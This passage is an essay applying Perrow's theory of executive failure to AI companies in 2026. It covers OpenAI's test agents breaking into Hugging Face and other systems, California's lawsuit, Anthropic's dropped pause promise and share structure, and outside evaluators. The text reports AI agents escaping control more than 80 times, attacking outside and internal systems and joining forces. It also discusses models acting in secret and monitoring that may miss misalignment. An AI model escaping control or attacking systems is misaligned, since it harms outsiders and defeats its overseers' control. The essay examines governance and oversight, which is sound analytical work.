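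Perrow wrote that finding the operator responsible preserves the system. At OpenAI no operator was at the controls, and the models were closest to the event. Blaming the models could also preserve the system, without anyone having to be fired. But OpenAI did not attribute the break-ins only to the models' behavior. It also admitted that warnings had gone astray and that it had not switched on its monitoring.

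Four competitors had similar incidents, which counts against blaming the executives of any one company. Pressure common to all four is a better explanation than four sets of executives independently deciding to accept the same danger. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, argues that competition gives each company little incentive to impose safety controls on its own. More than a thousand employees of the leading companies seem to agree. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, they signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

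Perrow would have been suspicious of a letter in which powerful people ask for help in restraining themselves. He complained that accounts of the financial crisis turned elites into victims, and these signatories help set the pace that worries them. They may be right that no company can stop alone without losing too much to its competitors. But a company gives up much less by monitoring its tests than by stopping. By late August OpenAI required monitoring for all training and tests in which its most capable models used tools, without waiting for its competitors or for a treaty. If competition had made this impossible in June, the only obvious change by August was that embarrassment had altered the incentives.

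Shared ignorance would also explain four similar incidents. Perhaps nobody in the field expected a model under test to attack outsiders, and the companies all tested in the same way. Anthropic's remark that leaving safeguards off is "standard" is some evidence for this. The companies may have copied one another, much as banks did with subprime securities.

Ignorance explains fairly well how the tests were designed. It explains less well what OpenAI did after 27 June, when its own responders already had an example. Anthropic's incidents are different because nobody is known to have warned the company, and the immediate cause was a mistake about a connection. An industry-wide habit could have made all four break-ins possible, but as far as anyone knows, only OpenAI decided to carry on after several warnings.

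That decision was an executive failure by Perrow's definition only if someone at the top knew of the danger before the break-in and accepted it. The published evidence covers only a team, some on-call staff and the leaders of incident response. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that some experts thought the models had crossed a red line in OpenAI's own risk policy. This is weak evidence of executive failure, because a company runs such tests partly to find out whether its models cross such lines. Continuing after it knew would be more serious, but by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all work with the main model involved.

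Evidence of whether anyone asked for the tests to be monitored, and how managers responded, could settle this. A manager's refusal because of the computing cost or a release date would be production pressure, and a refusal from the top after a warning would be executive failure. If nobody asked, ignorance or carelessness is more likely.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Rob Bonta, the attorney general who had negotiated the company's restructuring a year earlier, called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks,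 and misled the public about its safeguards. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to give details. He says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. It pointed to its technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards, and complained that California was singling it out for something every major AI company had found. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports the same reply.

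The last part of this reply recalls the P&O trial, where industry practice set the standard. But not all of OpenAI's competitors had received the warnings that OpenAI had. Foreseeability is also easier to prove than executive failure, because it concerns what a reasonable company should have expected, while Perrow needs to show what executives actually knew. California could win on foreseeability without settling what they knew. Its stronger claim, that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, is closer to Perrow's question, but no court has tested it yet.

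California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and also calls the company a public nuisance. It wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which would trouble OpenAI even less than the NRC's early fines troubled Northeast Utilities. A different way of counting could produce a far higher total. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants court-ordered changes, which would probably matter more than the money.

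Other states had already sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, which is separate from the tests. In June the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI and Altman of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety and ignoring repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Florida's complaint comes close to Perrow's definition of executive failure because it alleges that a named chief executive disregarded warnings and put commercial gain ahead of safety, but a prosecutor's allegation about motive is not evidence of it.

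### Who investigated, and who decided what to publish

Since Three Mile Island, Perrow had distrusted accident investigations by people with a stake in the result. OpenAI led the investigation of its own incident and announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review (OpenAI, 2026). The security firm CrowdStrike checked the main findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers, who were presumably expecting lawsuits.

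Each publication made the break-ins look worse. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points that OpenAI had added to its first announcement. OpenAI said at the time that it had found no evidence of similar behavior by other models or agents, so the incident looked isolated, as Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) observed. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had failed to notice for weeks what the agents were doing. The technical report then revealed that one team had noticed in May, and that agents from another internal model had joined in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. News of a hijacked German wiki followed in September, and California's figure of more than 80 incidents in November.

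This sequence does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, because an honest investigation also finds more as it goes on. Some of its choices are harder to excuse. The sixteen-entry timeline in its blog post omits the 27 June decision to let the test continue, although the technical report includes it. Two members of Congress asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and one said that it had refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). European law requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

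OpenAI did let two staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days investigating at the company. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and commented on its structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text.

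The report's limited scope matters more than its redactions. It covered mostly what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and OpenAI's own investigation were all outside its remit. The investigators therefore could not check whether leaders had been unaware of the message board, the claim that most protects OpenAI's executives. OpenAI later cited the report in its defense against California, as an independent report that it had "commissioned and published". The report was independent within its scope, but it did not cover the point that California disputes.

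METR has called for fuller investigations of incidents like these. According to The Decoder, it wants to know whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether a company's remedies would work, which it thinks could take weeks or months to find out. These are good questions about the models, but Perrow would also have asked about budgets, deadlines and who had the authority to stop a test. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks and access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information, so METR's investigators at least have more time to ask such questions.

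Outsiders with the power to demand documents have their own interests. Bonta accepted OpenAI's safety commitments in 2025 and has reason to show that he is enforcing them. Fifteen states joined in demanding answers from the company, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released", although OpenAI never released it. But prosecutors can at least ask for internal messages that OpenAI would not choose to publish, and a judge can compel the company to hand them over.

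Hugging Face had to deal with an attack it had done nothing to invite. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had to ask because OpenAI's test setup did not oblige it to pay for harm to outsiders.

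## Anthropic in 2026: a dropped pause commitment and a stock-market listing

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether its executives recognized the danger of the tests that went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's leaders have been much more open about the dangers of AI, because warning about them is part of how the company presents itself. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a developer that would take safety more seriously. In 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and in November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

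### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, came to include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and hoped to work out the details later.

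In the wording PC Gamer quotes, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outstrips its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic restated it in October 2024 as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The pause did not depend on what competitors were doing.

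The promise had some effect. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to build better filters and that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But the promise depended on the board's willingness to keep it, since Anthropic's board could rewrite the policy at any time.

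### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for dropping the pause commitment. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

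The announcement adds three practical difficulties. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Second, the American government had moved slowly on AI safety and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which called the strongest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

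Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that pauses loses customers as well as influence over safety, and its executives could make the same argument about collective action whichever loss worried them more.

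Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it can too. The promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is roughly the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy.

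In February Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. We cannot tell from the timing whether the company was being honest or cynical, because an honest company might prefer to withdraw a promise early rather than break it later, and a cynical one would also want to withdraw it before keeping it required any sacrifice.

### Who can overrule the chief executive?

Under the February policy, chief executive Dario Amodei and a designated safety official have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, afterward. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Changes to the policy itself need the board's approval "in consultation with" the trust,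 so the trust could advise against dropping the pause, but the policy gave it no veto.

Anthropic, like OpenAI's company, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not determine what directors should do when these conflict. Delaware law also lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance them, so people endangered by an AI system cannot use the duty to stop it.

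The listing in November divided votes from money more sharply than most companies do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, goes through the five kinds of share:

| Who holds them | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T, one share) | Elects a majority of the board, four of seven directors | None |
| The co-founders' company (Class F, one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
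| Public investors and others, including the founders (Class A) | The remaining 49.9 percent | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners (Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters | None |

The filing warns that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The seven founders lose their special share only when fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

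This arrangement could help safety, because investors who cannot dismiss the managers have less power to demand quick results, and companies that only just meet analysts' profit forecasts tend to have more injuries. But investors also could not remove managers they thought reckless.

The trust is therefore the main check on the founders. It has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic listed. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

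The trustees have no say in daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Their main power is to choose and remove directors, and they have not always used it fully. In early October, one of their four board seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have won any vote that split evenly between the two groups, even though the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats.

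KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, adds that the board has a safety and risk committee. Its members, both elected by the trust, are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors, which Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, so an exemption meant for companies with a controlling owner has given management more influence.

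Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision only by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff might manage it by voting with the founders. The trustees might also hesitate to use their power for fear of making things worse. Fortune (2026) describes a law paper that calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker whose independent directors could override its owner to protect its social mission. The paper warns that such guardians may both harm investors and defeat the mission. OpenAI's directors came close to doing that in 2023, when four of them dismissed Sam Altman and three of those four then lost their seats.

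### What the filing tells investors

In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and how much the company would sacrifice for safety. By his account, Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and that any slowdown has to be industry-wide.

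On this account the mission and the profits seldom conflict, because Anthropic has to stay at the frontier both to make AI safer and to make money. They would conflict if the next model were profitable but too dangerous to build, which is the case the old promise to pause covered. The directors' duty to balance three interests allows them to choose safety in that case, but doesn't require it.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The filing focuses on investors' losses because that is its legal purpose, but nobody has to write an equally detailed document for people who bear the risk without owning shares.

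### The bills to pay

In an updated filing on 2 November, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitments are spread over many years, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September. That is slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue Anthropic would take in over a year at the same rate.

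Anthropic orders computing capacity long before it needs it, so it has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered. A long pause would leave it paying for computers while it had no new models to sell. The shareholders' lack of votes would not relieve this pressure, because Anthropic would owe the money to suppliers. Some suppliers are also shareholders. Google, for example, sells Anthropic computing capacity and holds about 13 percent of the company. Suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, though Zinner stresses that the existence of these rights does not show that suppliers have used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

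The pressure is not yet acute. Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together these sums are more than three times what falls due in the first year. Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model for some months, so it would be hard to defend releasing a dangerous one by arguing that the company could not survive a delay.

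The founders have a personal stake too. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of them, which would still leave about $4 billion each. The pledge weakens the argument that they want profit for themselves, but they still have a reason to want a high share price because it would increase the amount they can give away.

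### The critics and Anthropic's defense

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using safety as a brand, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

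The signatories disagree about much else. Nate Soares runs an institute that warns superintelligent AI could kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon became known under the name "Beff Jezos" for wanting AI to advance as fast as possible. These differences make the group hard to dismiss as one faction, but its members may object to different things. Some also run AI companies and might benefit if Anthropic lost its reputation for safety.

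The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, because Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons. By the end of May, the company had also published marked-up copies of three further revisions. The statement gives no example of self-serving regulation. Rules that bound every developer might well suit Anthropic, but they would also solve the collective action problem that the company blamed for the change. The accusation about racing is much stronger, because Anthropic's own filing supports it.

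Other critics focused on the promise itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless from any AI company.

In its defense, Anthropic argues that a developer that cares about safety has to stay at the frontier. If dangerous AI would arrive at about the same time whatever Anthropic did, a pause by Anthropic would do little except remove one of the more careful companies from the frontier. This is a serious argument, and anyone who rejects it should explain how a pause by one company would slow the others.

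Anthropic says competitors copied its first policy within months. If they followed a strong promise, they may also follow a weaker one. Anthropic's influence on competitors is much of its case for staying at the frontier, but it also makes the company more responsible for the pace of AI development.

Another problem with the defense is that it compares Anthropic's risks with its competitors', much as the court in the Herald of Free Enterprise case compared P&O's precautions with those of other shipping lines. Almost any risk can look acceptable as long as somebody else is more reckless. Anthropic has partly guarded against this by promising to admit when it thinks its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, but it could still go ahead after admitting it.

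### METR's review

In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers its models posed as of mid-July. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low, partly because its models were unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, and partly because its training, tests and monitoring made serious misalignment unlikely or would limit the harm.

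Three members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

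A model's limited abilities are a good reason to think it is safe today, but Anthropic is working to remove those limits. The company acknowledges, among other weaknesses in its argument, that its models might be better at acting in secret than it believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as the models grow. If METR is right, the safety of each new model will depend more on the safeguards METR found less convincing.

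METR's access for this review was limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed. The criticism is more credible because Anthropic let it through.

Anthropic withheld more in November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a plausible reason, and even a safety reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

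In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This uncertainty supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are hard to apply. It also shows why it matters who applies them, because an uncertain result leaves the decision to the company.

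### Was it executive failure?

Anthropic broke no law by openly dropping a voluntary promise, so the change does not fit Perrow's definition of executive failure as knowingly taking risks in violation of the law. At most it could meet his broader wording, in which top executives make deliberate choices that they know will do harm. The decision was clearly deliberate, and the people who made it clearly knew AI could be dangerous. But believing that the technology could one day cause a catastrophe is different from knowing that a particular model is unsafe. Executives at Countrywide, by contrast, had written about their own loans, not about lending in general. METR, which had more access than most outsiders, thought the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. Nobody has shown that the company went ahead with a model it knew to be dangerous after dropping the promise, or that the policy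 change led to its misconfigured security tests, in which Claude models broke into outside systems.

If internal papers show that in early 2026 Anthropic's leaders expected a coming model to fail the old requirement and weighed the revenue they would lose by pausing, the February decision would look much more like Northeast's decision to keep cutting. If no model was close to failing it, Anthropic's claim that it was preparing for a future problem would be more believable.

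Anthropic's later decisions will be easier to judge. If the chief executive released a model to meet a sales target after staff or outside evaluators warned that its safeguards were inadequate, that would be strong evidence of executive failure. If Anthropic held back a profitable model while its competitors released theirs, and none of its remaining promises required it to, that would be strong evidence against executive failure. Keeping its ASL-3 safeguards would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic has already said it can afford them.

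Perrow expected such evidence to come out mainly in court, but Anthropic's employees may be able to provide it sooner. In the February policy, the company promises to show most of its staff the complete risk reports, to investigate anonymous complaints, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's departing employees had no such assurance before May 2024. But Anthropic's promises are voluntary too, and its board can change them as it changed the promise to pause.

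## Measures that shift power over safety at AI companies

Anthropic's board changed the company's promise to pause, and OpenAI dissolved its safety teams. If Perrow was right, neither decision is surprising. Safety teams, culture programs and risk reports can work well while the people at the top want them to, but the memos and task forces at Millstone achieved little without that support.

A measure would have helped at Millstone only if it took at least one decision away from people who gained from the danger. To check whether a measure at an AI company does this, one can ask who can stop a release, who sees the evidence, who may publish it and who pays for harm.

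### The nuclear industry inspects itself

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up and now fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors include engineers on loan from other plants. INPO grades each plant and discusses the grade with the plant's executives, but does not publish it.

The nuclear industry clearly needed a way for companies to share information about failures. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that the relief valve failure at Three Mile Island had happened eleven times elsewhere, and that companies had not told one another.

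The political scientist Joseph Rees made the best-known case for INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He argued that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor, so each company had a stake in how the others ran theirs. INPO used this shared interest to press executives, who learned how their plants compared with their peers'. Rees's main example is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed in 1987 after operators slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant privately for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it took its complaints about senior management to the company's board, and the top executives left. Rees thought INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's backing.

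Financial incentives helped too. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums and investors use them to judge utility shares. The Academy contrasts this with the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl as a global version of INPO. The association has little authority and no such financial incentive behind it, and it mostly shares information. Peer review seems to work much better when somebody else can punish a bad result.

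Millstone gives good reason for Perrow's doubts. INPO went through the plant's problems with the company's trustees in 1995, and a year later the trustees approved deeper cuts. INPO had no power to close a reactor, and the plant's neighbors could not read INPO's findings. Perrow also thought private ownership was part of the problem. In 2011 he wrote that private firms have an incentive, and often the power, to resist effective regulation, and that Europe's mostly state-run plants appeared to be safer.

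AI companies depend on each other's safety much as nuclear utilities do, since a disaster at one would bring suspicion and regulation on all of them. But in INPO's early years most American utilities had no competitors in their regions, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and what an inspector learns about safety at one may be useful to its rivals.

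### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

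The arrangement mainly changes who sees the evidence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR could read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly below two and wrote that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public version was not false, but it sounded more certain than the company was, and the public could learn this only from someone who had read both versions.

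METR's right to publish is weaker. After Anthropic made redactions in November, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but cannot evaluate it themselves, which matters because METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR's reviews of Anthropic have been blunt, and it does not depend on the companies for money. It takes no payment for its risk assessments,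 although companies supply access and free use of their models, and by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has is harder to answer. A bank supervisor works for a government that can fine the bank or close it. METR can only publish, and if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could only tell people so. This might embarrass a company that sells itself on safety, but it would not stop the company from releasing a model.

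An accountant checks a company's books against settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, argues that talk of "auditing" is therefore premature, and that the evidence itself should be public so that standards can develop. If she is right, an evaluator's verdict without the evidence is worth much less than an auditor's signature on a company's accounts.

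### OpenAI's narrower version

In September, Sam Altman made a promise like Amodei's, also using the words "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

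Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company.

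That last restriction is serious because the experimental model involved in the July break-ins was never released, so the same rule would have kept findings about it from the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before a release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. To protect Hugging Face, someone needed the power to stop a test, since stopping a release would not have helped.

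The most promising term in Transluce's agreement is that the complete, unredacted report goes to the OpenAI board committee that can halt a release, and Transluce can complain to that committee directly. This gives the directors at least one source of information that Altman does not control.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

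Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without the company's advance approval. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. But an employee with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to make it through a channel that the company watches, particularly after the dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn.

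EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding.

METR's part looks more substantial than Goodfire's. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also credits OpenAI for choosing credible assessors when nobody forced it to.

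### Auditors by New Year

In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX committed, at least on paper, to outside checks. They agreed on deadlines in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

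The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline. The companies choose the auditors and write the standards. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The accord could still be useful if it leads all six companies to accept terms like those METR has at Anthropic, because each would then find it harder to argue that openness puts it at a disadvantage.

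### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model before release. They must also summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But each company writes its own framework, and can change it by publishing the new version with a justification. Anthropic did this when it dropped its promise to pause, so a law of this kind would not have prevented the change.

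SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. For example, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so it is doubtful whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify on that ground. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

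New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act under an agreement that removed this ban, which would have limited the companies' power more than any other part of the act.

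The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. But these powers mostly concern models on sale in Europe, and largely do not cover a model that a company only tests or uses in California.

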